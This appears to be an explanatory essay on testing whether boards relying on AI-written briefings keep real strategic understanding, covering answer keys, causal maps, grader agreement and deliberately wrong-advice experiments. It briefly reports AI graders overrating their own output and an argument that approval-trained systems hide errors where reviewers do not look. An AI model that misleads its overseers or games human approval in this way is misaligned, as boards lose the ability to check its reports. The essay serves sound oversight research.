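# Measuring whether AI decision support preserves human strategic understanding

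## What strategic understanding is, and why a good decision does not prove it

An AI decision support system supplies analysis, options or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Company boards, ministers and regulators increasingly base large decisions on briefings that such a system wrote or shaped. Some of those decisions concern AI itself, such as whether to release a model, whether to pause a training run, or where to set the legal threshold for stricter rules. Philosophers, safety engineers and psychologists have each examined in their own way whether these people still understand what they are deciding.

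A board can approve a sound recommendation without understanding it. The minutes would show the same briefing, discussion, vote and good result whether or not the members had followed every step.

Suppose a fictional board of nine members at an AI company decides four times a year whether to release a model. Each time, it relies on an AI-written briefing with 40 checkable claims, such as a test score, the cause of a failure or the likely cost of a delay. If the AI recommends the wrong course one time in ten and the board approves every recommendation, the chance that all four decisions in a year are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the members instead understand the briefings well enough to catch half of the wrong recommendations, and never overturn a right one, the chance rises to 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Four right decisions are therefore only about 1.24 times as likely from a board that understands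 its briefings as from one that approves everything. It would take 43 right decisions in a row, or nearly eleven years of meetings, for that ratio to reach ten to one. This calculation also assumes that someone can tell afterwards which decisions were right.

Results mostly measure the quality of the advice. To learn what the people who received it understand, researchers have to define understanding and measure it directly.

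### Grasp, fabric and "true enough"

Strategic understanding is a grasp of a decision's aims, causes, assumptions and alternatives that lets a person reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. The definition draws on the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin, which *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) applies to safety engineering. For Elgin, a person who understands a topic can use what they know about it to draw inferences, argue and act, rather than only recite it.

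Elgin also compares understanding to a fabric of commitments that support one another. A board member who can say what would happen to the case for release if the testers had left out skilled attackers has some of this understanding, which takes more than remembering that the model passed its misuse test. Not all of the commitments have to be literally true. Engineers and scientists use models that distort on purpose, and Elgin calls such a model a "felicitous falsehood" when the distortion brings out what matters. A briefing that sorts all attackers into novices and experts is false of real people but may still be true enough to base a decision on. Someone who understands the briefing knows that it simplifies and roughly when the simplification would mislead.

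Bloomfield is most worried about coherence. An account can be perfectly coherent, but on Elgin's view it is a delusion unless evidence ties it to the world. Language models are very good at producing coherent text, so Bloomfield fears that automation will give organisations more safety documents, faster and with more apparent consistency, while fewer people understand the systems those documents describe. Asking people whether they understand will not reveal this, because people believe they have a detailed grasp of a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

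*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) breaks grasp down into five capabilities, each something the decision-maker can personally do. The right-hand column applies them to the fictional board.

| Capability | What the person can do | On the board |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace why the main claims follow from the evidence, and pick out the ones that carry the case | Says which five of the 40 claims the release rests on |
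| Explain | Tell the case as a connected story, in their own words, to a challenger | Answers a sceptical regulator without the briefing in hand |
| Predict | Say how the case would behave if evidence weakened or the use changed | Says what follows if the outside testers had two days instead of two weeks |
| Challenge | Produce plausible objections and spot simplifications that do too much work | Notices that the briefing considers only attackers who work alone |
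| Revise | Say how the case would have to change to support the decision, and whether that is feasible | Names the extra evidence that would turn a "hold" into a "release" |

Barrett and colleagues ask for all five capabilities on four objects: the argument that the system is safe, the system in its surroundings, the decision with its consequences, and the choice of frame, meaning why the organisation faces this decision rather than another. They make the frame a requirement that must be met separately, since someone can do well on everything else and still answer the wrong question. When they tried their method on an invented robotics company, the team started with whether to deploy an AI coding agent and ended with a smaller decision, to invest in controls and gather evidence first. Questioning the frame is a large part of what "strategic" adds to "understanding". If a board can argue fluently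 for "release" over "hold" but has never asked why a limited release to vetted customers is missing from the options, more technical knowledge will not fill that gap in its understanding.

The five capabilities are still a reasoned proposal. Barrett and colleagues designed tests for each one to inform a Personal Understanding Statement written by the decision-maker, but nobody on the team has taken the tests yet. There is no evidence yet that people who can explain a case can also predict how it would change, or that either skill leads to better decisions. A tester should therefore score the five capabilities separately and be cautious about adding the scores together.

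### Direct grasp and warranted deference

No board member can reconstruct all 40 claims in a technical briefing, so every board would fail a standard that required it. Barrett and colleagues therefore distinguish two modes of grasp. A person has direct grasp of a part of the case if they can reconstruct, explain and defend it without help. A person who cannot reconstruct the part can still have warranted deference if they know what role it plays and can give defensible grounds for trusting those who produced it.

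Suppose a claim in the briefing rests on a statistical method that none of the nine members knows. One member says, "An outside laboratory with full access to the model ran this. It has found serious faults in our work before, and if it is wrong here, the case for release fails." Another says that the briefing seemed thorough. Only the first member's deference is warranted, but the two votes look identical in the minutes.

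Two problems remain open. The first is that deference often runs in chains. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who defers to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. They ask what criteria would show that such a chain is justified and do not claim to have an answer. The second problem is specific to AI-written briefings. Barrett and colleagues write of trusting the grasp of those who produced the material, which suggests that somebody has direct grasp. If an AI system wrote the analysis and no human reconstructed it, there may be no such person. Deference would then have to rest on the system's tested reliability on claims of that kind, and a member who defers should be able to say what the tests found.

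### Decisions that are few, disputed and never replayed

Most of what people know about judging advice comes from repeated tasks. A radiologist, for example, reads thousands of scans and often learns later what the patient had. Governance decisions on AI differ from such tasks in several ways that matter for testing.

Release decisions are rare, so a year yields only a handful of data points. People also disagree about the values that should guide them. Two well-informed members can agree on all 40 claims and still vote differently, because one gives more weight to patients who would benefit from an earlier release and the other to strangers who would bear the risk. It is also impossible to observe what the rejected option would have done. For example, nobody will know what would have followed from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release.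 The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, and had been expected to debut in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

It is also harder to detect a mistake when a board withholds a model than when it releases one. People may well find out if a released model causes serious harm, but if the board withholds a model that would have been harmless, nothing happens to reveal the mistake and the decision looks prudent. A tester who counts bad outcomes will therefore give a timid board a perfect score, whether or not it understands its decisions.

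### The Capability–Comprehension Gap

In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) introduced the term "Capability–Comprehension Gap" for cases where people's performance with AI assistance improves while their own mental model of the task decays.

The proposed mechanism is roughly as follows. An expert normally builds a solution and, in doing so, decides which assumptions matter and what evidence is missing. When an AI system delivers the finished product, the expert skips those steps and only judges whether the result looks plausible. Because the text is fluent, people stop checking once it sounds right, instead of continuing until it has survived a test as they did before, and unexamined assumptions accumulate. On ordinary days the assistance makes up for whatever the person no longer knows, so the loss shows only when something unusual happens and the person has to work out which assumption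 failed.

The Cognitive Integrity Threshold is the least understanding that a person in a given role must retain for their oversight to be meaningful. Someone below it still signs off on decisions, but without providing real oversight. The threshold consists of three capacities. Verification is the ability to find unsupported steps and contradictions hidden by fluent language. Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning under time pressure without an automated summary. Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise when evidence is missing or uncertainty is too high, and to stop. Strength in one capacity does not make up for weakness in another.

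Lin and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. A person may be suspicious of the AI today and still lose the ability to oversee it over a few years of use. Someone else may accept nearly every recommendation and still be able to analyze the case themselves when necessary. This is the paper's most useful point for designing tests, because how often people defer to the AI is a poor guide to what they could do without it, and vice versa.

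Lin and colleagues give no unit or pass mark for the threshold and no procedure for finding one, and they report no experiment. They call the concept abstract by design, so that each field can fill it in, and offer a short template covering what people must still understand, how to check it without AI, and what failure would look like. Their worked examples come from software engineering, healthcare and education, so a board would have to write its own.

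Their boldest claim is that oversight tends to collapse at a threshold instead of declining smoothly. The diagram illustrating this claim isn't based on data. The claim may be right, and how to test oversight depends on whether it is. If there is a threshold, testers should find it and keep people well away from it. If the decline is gradual, there is no such point to find, and the pass mark is a choice about acceptable risk, as it is in a driving test. Until someone produces the data, it seems safer to treat any pass mark as a choice and require whoever sets it to justify it.

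### Is unaided understanding worth preserving?

If AI advice is better than human judgement and always available, it is fair to ask why anyone should care what a board can do without it. Hardly anybody misses long division. Ministers act on actuarial tables they could not compute, and patients swallow drugs whose chemistry they could not begin to describe. Modern institutions work because people rely on what others know, and adding a machine to the list of others may seem a small step. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) set out reasons to expect more of this: software costs almost nothing to copy, and if developers learned to train reliably truth-seeking systems, people would have less reason to fear deception from them than from human advisers. (The essay also mentions a cost, that people may lose the incentive to reason well once AI systems make the decisions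 that matter.)

A harder version of the objection is that a board that thinks for itself will sometimes overturn good advice. In the example above, the members caught half of the wrong recommendations, which gains five correct decisions in every hundred. They lose all of that gain if they also overturn more than one in eighteen of the right ones. A board whose understanding is confident but slightly wrong could easily make worse decisions than one that approves every recommendation.

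The best current evidence on how human judgement compares with AI comes from forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a platform where people and programs predict events. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935, so the data give no reason to think either team was better. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark, against people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disagrees, because the company has not found AI equal to its forecasters in work for clients. The company sells human forecasts and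 admits that its sample is small, but it is right that Metaculus questions are short-term. For example, the spring round asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. No benchmark exists for questions like whether a model release will do serious harm within five years.

Still, the objection remains fairly strong. The humans in these comparisons are among the best forecasters, and companies do not choose directors for their forecasting records. On short-range questions with clear answers, an ordinary board is probably already worse than a good AI system, so the case for unaided understanding cannot depend on the board predicting better.

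One of Wilson's results does favour the board. A team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points below the professionals and far below the team of the ten best bots. The quality of AI advice varies widely, so somebody has to know how good the advice on offer is.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that when developers train systems on human approval, the remaining mistakes concentrate where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Systems that share training data and weights also tend to share mistakes, so a second AI opinion may add less than it seems to. In most fields people find such errors by trying things and seeing what breaks, but an over-optimistic safety assessment can put a dangerous system into the world before anyone notices the flaw. A calculator is a poor analogy because its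 user chooses the sum and anybody can check the one right answer by other means, whereas an AI that writes a briefing chooses which 40 claims to include.

Bowkis and colleagues write about automated safety research, not boards, though a release briefing draws on that kind of research. Their argument also poses a problem for anyone using it to defend human oversight. If the mistakes are concentrated where reviewers do not look, a board with decent understanding may miss them too. The reply from error therefore supports testing whether a board catches mistakes, but it does not justify assuming that an informed board does.

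Accountability is a different reason why human understanding matters. Bloomfield generalises a principle from British nuclear safety regulation that decision-makers should understand the risks well enough to make valid decisions and accept responsibility for them. Where a role makes adequate understanding impossible, Lin and colleagues want the organisation to redesign the interaction, narrow the role or reassign the responsibility. But an AI system cannot resign or appear before a court, so the responsibility passes to another person, whose understanding must then be assessed.

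The reply from conflicting values seems to me-free of any assumption about accuracy.

The board needs strategic understanding even if the AI never gets a fact wrong. A recommendation to release already depends on a judgment about how to weigh earlier benefits for users against risks to people who never agreed to them, and better forecasts do not settle that judgment. An AI system might infer the board's values from its past votes, and might do so well, but only someone who understands the aims and the alternatives can tell whether it did.

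These replies support a weaker claim about human oversight than people sometimes make. A board needs to keep understanding its aims, the assumptions the case depends on, the options the briefing left out, and its reasons for trusting the parts it cannot follow. The replies give no reason for directors to be able to write the briefing themselves, and Lin and colleagues do not ask for that either.

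### Five ways to measure it

Since outcomes reveal so little, testers create situations in which a board that understands will behave differently from one that does not. They have five main ways of doing so:

- Deliberately wrong advice: the testers give the board a recommendation that they have made wrong as a whole, and see whether it follows.
- Planted errors: they insert single known flaws among the 40 claims of an otherwise sound briefing, and count how many the members flag and how many sound claims they flag by mistake.
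- Unaided defence: an examiner asks a member to explain and defend a decision, in speech or writing, without AI.
- Appropriate reliance: the testers compare when members follow the AI with when the AI is right.
- Withdrawal test: they compare what members can do without AI before and after a period of using it.

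## Setting up a test: the answer key, the first judgement and the comparison group

All five measures depend on work the tester does before anyone on the board opens a briefing. The tester needs a standard to mark against, a record of what each member thought beforehand, and another group to compare the members with.

### Writing the answer key

The answer key is a list, fixed in advance by independent experts, of what a test-taker should know or catch. For the fictional board's release decision, the tester might hire three experts who had no part in the briefing, give them the source documents that the AI had, and ask each of them separately what the decision turns on. Their lists should cover four kinds of item:

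- Assumptions, such as that the outside testers had as much access to the model as a determined attacker would have.
- Causal links, such as that a release in stages gives the company more time to notice misuse before it spreads.
- Alternatives, such as releasing only to vetted customers.
- Reversal conditions, meaning findings that should change the decision, such as a second laboratory getting past the model's safeguards within a day.

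The merged list will probably be too long. Barrett and colleagues' register, in which decision-makers note what they do not grasp, can help to shorten it. Each entry records whether the person understands the item and, separately, whether the decision depends on it. Experts can ask whether the decision depends on each candidate item and drop those that would change nobody's choice. Barrett and colleagues' four objects and five capabilities also form a grid of 20 cells for checking coverage. Empty cells would show, for example, that the experts have written a dozen items on the safety argument and none on why the board faces this choice.

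Each item also needs marking instructions. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026), a protocol for testing how AI systems judge scientific results, recommends recording the source, the expected conclusion, the boundary of acceptable answers, a rating of how ambiguous the case is, and who verified it and when. Testers are most likely to skip the boundary. In one of Lavinda's chemistry cases, the product's measured weight is 121% of the maximum the reaction could yield. A student who suspects that the product is still wet and a student who suspects a weighing error have both noticed the problem, but one of them would be marked wrong if the key accepted only one explanation.

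The experts don't need to know the right decision to do any of this. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to play city councillors. A company that had contaminated the local water proposed a way of dealing with the damage in exchange for the city dropping its lawsuits. Participants wrote an essay justifying their decision, using seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy. The score did not depend on whether they accepted or rejected the proposal. An essay earned a point for each argument that matched a list of valid ones, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy. It lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors.

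That list could be exhaustive because every argument had to come from the seven documents. But directors know things that are not in the briefing, and one of them will eventually make a good point that no expert thought of. The tester should decide beforehand how to handle such points. A workable rule is for the experts to judge each new point without knowing who made it and, if they accept it, add it to the key and have everyone's answers marked again.

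### Errors and value disagreements

Five kinds of error can go into the key even when nobody knows whether the board should release the model.

| Error | Example in the release briefing | How an expert settles it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The outside testers had two weeks (they had two days) | Checks the record |
| Bad arithmetic | 12 failures in 400 attempts is 0.3% (it is 3%) | Redoes the sum |
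| Invalid inference | No tester found a working attack, so none exists | Accepts the premise and shows that the conclusion can still be false |
| Omitted option | The choice is between "release" and "hold" | Names a feasible option that a reasonable member might prefer |
| Misreported source | The laboratory cleared the model (its report says "inconclusive") | Reads the source |

An omitted option is the hardest of these to mark fairly, because anyone can invent another. I would count an omission only if the experts had independently listed the missing option as feasible.

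Graders can recognise such faults fairly consistently, at least in puzzles. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model argue for wrong answers to logic and pattern problems, and two coders examined 60 of these arguments. They found missing evidence in 10, false or invented evidence in 26, and a wrong conclusion from valid evidence in 30. Arguments for correct answers had almost none of these faults.

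The answer key should leave out values, because a member who weighs users against bystanders differently from her colleagues has not made a mistake. The experts should exclude any item that two people would still disagree about if they agreed on all the facts. Many sentences in a briefing mix facts and values. "The risk is acceptable", for example, combines an estimate of how likely harm is, which evidence can support or undermine, with a view of how much harm is tolerable, which has to come from the board. The experts should split such a sentence and score only the estimate. They can also score whether a member's votes are consistent with her own values. A member who says she would accept at most a 1% chance of serious harm, and then votes to release on an estimate of 3% that she does not dispute, has made an error by her own standards.

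Some factual disagreements cannot be resolved yet, such as whether a release will cause serious harm within five years. Lavinda's approach to contested topics is useful for these. The marker grades the person's use of evidence rather than their conclusion, checking whether they can trace a claim to its source, know what kind of evidence supports it, state the uncertainty and claim no more than the evidence allows.

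### When the AI under test drafts the key

Having the AI draft the answer key and experts correct it saves money, but it may bias the key toward the AI's answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect. They had 410 annotators assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, with five people per excerpt, and used the majority's labels as the reference. In the main experiment, the majority agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels when people worked without seeing them, and with 81% to 87% when people saw them first and were free to reject them.

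Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against both references. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 even though the model had not improved. The content of the reference also changed. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared 4 times when people worked alone and 19 times when they reviewed the AI's suggestions. The participants were crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task. Experts may be less influenced by the suggestions, but the study did not test them.

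Models that write both the questions and the answers for a test gain a similar advantage. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models' scores on tests they had written themselves with their scores on tests written by people. The models generally scored higher on their own tests. Wrong answers in the answer key accounted for 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, because a model tends to repeat the same mistake when it takes the test.

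Suppose independent experts write an answer key of 20 items for the fictional board, and the AI's briefing covers 14 of them. A member who repeats the briefing perfectly scores 14 out of 20, or 70%. If the same AI drafts the key and leaves out the same six items, that member scores 14 out of 14, and the test cannot detect what the briefing lacked.

The experts should therefore finish their lists before they see any AI output. A different AI system might suggest extra items afterwards, though systems with similar training tend to miss the same things, as Bowkis and colleagues warn.

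### The first judgement

The first judgement is the member's recorded view before seeing the AI's advice. Without it, a tester cannot tell whether a member who votes with the AI was persuaded by it or already held that view. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that even with this record, testers cannot infer reliance from cases where the first judgement and the advice agree, so the formulas for reliance leave those cases out.

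Experiments commonly follow the sequence in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), where participants give an answer and rate their confidence, see the advice, then give a final answer and a new rating. Before any discussion, a board member could write down on her own which option she prefers, her confidence from 0 to 100, her main reasons and what would change her mind. Confidence is worth recording because it is associated with how people treat advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were surer of their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), although this came from an unplanned analysis of only 27 participants.

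The form should also allow "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice lowered the share of answers where people withheld judgement by 30 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 17 points when nothing was at stake. If the form forces a choice at the start, the tester can't tell when a member who was unsure becomes certain because of the AI's advice.

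Writing down a first judgement can change the judgement. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) required an answer before the advice because showing the task and the advice together can produce artificially high over-reliance. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews research in which people who decided first followed wrong advice less often, but experts who decided first also made less use of advice that was better than their own view. If the board normally opens the AI's briefing straight away, members will be more careful in a test that makes them think first than they are in their actual meetings.

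Zhi and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much an independent start can matter. Participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, by now an old model, during the first third of the task, throughout, during the last third, or never. Their average essay scores were:

| Time allowed | AI in first third | AI throughout | AI in last third | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
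| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

With half an hour, people who began alone wrote better essays on average, but no difference between any two groups was statistically significant. With ten minutes, the order reversed, and both groups that had the AI from the start significantly outscored the group that got it late. Overall, the effect of when people got the AI clearly depended on how much time they had. When time allowed, starting alone and consulting the AI later also had a further benefit, because these people made about as many valid arguments as those who never had the AI and balanced the two sides more evenly.

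The tester randomly assigns some participants to skip the first judgement, to measure how much making one affects their results. Suppose people who record a first judgement later cover 12 of the 20 key items, and people who go straight to the briefing cover 9. Recording a judgement first then raised coverage by about three items, and 9 is the better estimate for a board that doesn't normally do so. The board's nine members are too few to split into two groups, so the estimate has to come from a larger pool of similar people.

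The tester cannot track changes of mind in the group that skipped the first judgement, but can estimate how common they were by comparing that group with one that never sees the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this method. If 60% of people who never see the AI's recommendation give a different answer from it, and only 24% of those who see it do, then an estimated 36 of every 60 people who would have disagreed accepted the recommendation, a rate of 60%. This is a group average and does not show which individuals changed their minds.

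### Recording a strategic view as a causal map

A causal map records more of a member's thinking than a vote and a confidence level, which leave out most of it. The map is a diagram in which each box is a variable and each arrow means that one variable affects another, with a plus sign if they move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. A member might draw a minus arrow from "time for outside testing" to "undiscovered flaws", and a plus arrow from "undiscovered flaws" to "serious misuse".

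Drawing a causal map can itself change a person's decision. In *Breaking the frame*, Hodgkinson, Bown and colleagues (1999) gave management students a strategic decision described in terms of either gains or losses. The wording swayed students who chose before drawing a causal map, but not those who drew the map first. A second study with senior managers, using a dilemma much like one their own organisation faced, gave similar results. Critics replied that simply telling people to think harder also removed the bias, and that the experiments did not show that framing matters in real strategy. Hodgkinson, Maule and colleagues (2002) defended both original conclusions in *Further reflections on the elimination of framing bias in strategic decision making*. If telling people to think harder is enough to remove the bias, testers have a wider problem, because almost any careful recording of a first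 judgement might change the decision.

When a map is scored by comparing it with an expert's, the result depends heavily on the method of comparison. *What's in a mental model of a dynamic system?* (Schaffernicht and Groesser, 2009) compares two textbook maps of a growing company, one with 11 arrows and the other with 17, in two ways. The "distance ratio" divides the number of differences by the largest number possible. It was 22/203, or about 11%, so the maps looked very similar. The "closeness" method counts shared arrows. The maps shared only three, which is 27% of the arrows in the smaller map and 18% of those in the larger, so by this measure they looked very different.

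The gap arises largely because the distance ratio counts every arrow missing from both maps as agreement, and most possible arrows are missing from any map. Level of detail also matters. One map had a single box, "growing action", where the other had a chain from revenue through the sales budget and hiring to the sales force. The two maps had much the same feedback loops, where an effect leads back to its cause, but neither method accounts for them. *How analyzing mental maps fail* reports that several common methods also gave inconsistent results on maps by 30 graduate students. Haque, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2023) later published this work in full.

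A tester can avoid some of this by giving everyone the same list of variables, but the list gives away part of the answer. A member who had never thought of "vetted customers only" will find it there. It is safer to let members draw freely first and hand out the list afterwards.

Expert disagreement is harder to deal with. Suppose two good experts each draw 12 arrows and have six in common. A member who reproduces the first expert's map scores 100% against it and 50% against the second, so the score mainly reflects whose school of thought she belongs to. *Scaling The Quality Of Teammates' Mental Models* (Mathieu, Heffner and Goodwin, 2005) uses the word "equifinality" in discussing a related point about teams, that different mental models can be equally good. Averaging the experts' maps does not help, because the average may be a map that no expert believes. A fairer method is to collect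 several expert maps and score only the arrows that all the experts drew. Where the experts differ, the examiner can ask the member to explain her choice. The examiner should also ask about any arrow that no expert drew before marking it wrong.

### Choosing the comparison group

Members who score low after an AI briefing might have scored just as badly after a briefing from their own staff, so a low score alone does not show that the AI lowered it. The right comparison depends on which factor's effect the tester wants to measure.

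| Comparison | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|
| AI briefing against no briefing, only the source documents | Everything the briefing changes at once, including what it selects and the reading it saves |
| Human-written briefing against no briefing | The effect of relying on a summary, whoever wrote it |
| AI briefing against a human-written one with the same content | The effect of the AI's wording and of knowing that an AI wrote it |

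Suppose the average is 12 key items with the documents alone, 9 with a human-written briefing and 8 with an AI briefing. Someone who compared only the AI briefing with the documents alone would report that AI lowered the board's average by four items, but three of those four are also lost with a human-written briefing.

The last comparison is informative only if the two briefings match closely, including in format. Wang and colleagues generated a text version and a diagram version of each AI argument from the same structure, so that both carried the same information, and showed them to 204 people who had already given a first answer. People with the diagram corrected the AI's errors more often on hard verbal problems, by 18 percentage points, but less often on visual problems, by 23 points. If layout alone can change results this much, a tester who compares a tidy AI briefing with a rambling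 human one would struggle to tell whether a difference came from the AI or from the layout.

To separate the effect of the wording from the effect of knowing who wrote it, the tester can give two groups the same text and tell only one that an AI wrote it. The label may not matter much, since annotators in a study by Schroeder and colleagues adopted the AI's suggestions at a similarly high rate whether or not the screen disclosed their source.

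Matching the content leaves out one of the main worries about AI briefings, which is that the AI decides which 40 claims the board sees. To test that, the tester needs another group whose briefing comes from a person who chose the claims independently from the same documents. Every group also needs the same, realistic amount of time. If Zhi and colleagues had run only the ten-minute version, they would have reached the opposite conclusion about early access to AI.

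### Checking that graders agree

Even a good answer key leaves room for judgement, so two people should mark the same answers separately, without knowing which group each answer came from. Their agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two graders mark 50 answers pass or fail and agree on 40, or 80%. If each passes half of the answers, they would agree 50% of the time by luck: both pass 25% of the time and both fail 25%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

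κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

The graders achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance. The raw percentage of agreement can be very misleading when nearly every answer gets the same mark. If each grader passes 45 of the 50 answers, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The same 40 agreements then give a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance, and the graders never failed the same answer.

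Zhi and colleagues used a language model to grade the essays, and one author checked a sample of 100 participants. The two agreed 94.7% of the time on whether an essay contained a given argument, but the average kappa was only 0.76, presumably because most essays lack most of the listed arguments and it is easy to agree that an argument is absent. AI grading saves a lot of work, but the grader should not be the system that wrote the briefing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models overrate their own output even with a detailed marking scheme, in one case by nearly 11 points, and that the bias was smaller on items that are easier to verify.

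Two graders can make the same mistake, so a high kappa does not show that the marks are correct. Schroeder and colleagues note that agreement rises automatically when both graders have seen the same AI suggestions. The disagreements behind a low kappa are often more informative. If eight of the ten disagreements concern the same item, that item is probably unclear, and the experts should rewrite it and try it on a few volunteers before any board member takes the test.

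## Testing decisions when the AI's advice is deliberately wrong

People who understand a decision should be hard to talk into a bad one, and giving them deliberately wrong advice tests this directly. The result means little unless it is compared with results from people who get correct advice on the same case and from people who get no advice and work from the source documents.

Chance should determine who gets which. With a large pool, the tester can randomise people, so that each person receives only one kind of advice. With a small group it is better to randomise cases, so that everyone goes through all three conditions. The nine members of the fictional board could each take three simulated decisions, which are invented but realistic cases that participants decide as if they were real:

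| Members | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three | Right advice | Wrong advice | No advice |
| Next three | Wrong advice | No advice | Right advice |
| Last three | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |

The tester can then compare each member's decisions across the three conditions, and an unusually hard case lowers performance equally in all three. Members should decide alone, because if one of them spots the bad advice and tells the other eight, the tester can't see who missed it. Each cell of the table still holds only three decisions, so the results will be rough unless the tester adds similar people from outside the board.

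### Gain, loss and the break-even point

The gain from right advice is the accuracy of people who receive it minus that of people who decide unaided. The loss from wrong advice is unaided accuracy minus the accuracy of people who receive it. Testers should report the follow rate, the share of decisions that match the advice, separately for right and wrong advice.

Take a choice between two options that people get right 60% of the time unaided, 80% of the time with right advice and 40% of the time with wrong advice. The gain and the loss are both 20 points. If the AI errs in e per cent of cases, expected accuracy is:

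80% − 0.4 × e%

That gives an accuracy of 76% for an AI that errs one time in ten, and 70% for one that errs one time in four. At an error rate of 50%, accuracy is back to 60% and the AI no longer helps. In general, the break-even error rate is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. All of this holds even if people can't tell when the AI errs. A group can be more accurate with an AI than without it and still go wrong whenever the AI does, so average accuracy is weak evidence of understanding.

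The break-even point also depends on the assumption that all mistakes are equally harmful. If a decision spoiled by wrong advice does nine times as much harm as a decision corrected by right advice does good, the break-even error rate in this example falls from 50% to 10%.

The follow rate tends to exaggerate the AI's influence. In the example, 60% of the people who receive wrong advice choose what it recommends, but 40% of them would have chosen that option anyway. The advice changed the outcome for the other 20% of recipients, which is the loss.

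### "Cognitive surrender" in reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used all three conditions to study "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In their first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. (In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) A third of the participants had no AI. The rest could open a chat with GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

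People without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when its advice was right and 31.5% when its advice was wrong, a gain of about 25 points and a loss of about 14. At those rates, the AI would have to be wrong more than about 64% of the time to lower average accuracy. People with the AI did better on average than people without it, even though it was wrong about half the time.

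When participants opened the chat, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. They opened it on only about half of the puzzles, so they followed wrong advice on roughly 42% of all the puzzles where the AI had a wrong answer. Accuracy dropped by only 14 points because many of them would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without the AI. Only the drop in accuracy comes from comparing randomly assigned conditions. Participants chose whether to open the chat, and those who did may have been the ones who were stuck.

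Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, and those assigned more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Asking participants how sure they are therefore won't show a tester who was misled. People who trusted AI more did worse when it was wrong, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test did better.

The second experiment gave roughly half of 485 people a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. Their accuracy on a puzzle without AI was 32.6%, against 46.9% for people with unlimited time. Among those who opened the chat at least twice, the limit lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the AI was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. People followed wrong advice almost as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), so they seem to have been about as willing to reject a wrong answer when hurried. However, most of the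 hurried people who rejected a wrong answer failed to find the right one.

In the third experiment, about half of 450 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they opened the chat and the AI was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They look much better at handling the AI, but the unaided results complicate the picture:

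| Third experiment | Unaided | Right advice | Wrong advice | Gain | Loss | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 26.1 points | 11.7 points | 69% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 16.8 points | 18.7 points | 47% |

The paid group improved so much on their own that wrong advice lowered their performance more, even though they followed it less. The difference between the two groups' losses could easily be chance, since each person answered only one puzzle without AI. The result still shows why a tester who sees people rejecting more bad advice should also check how well they do without AI. Participants received pay and feedback together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped, and boards could rarely have such feedback.

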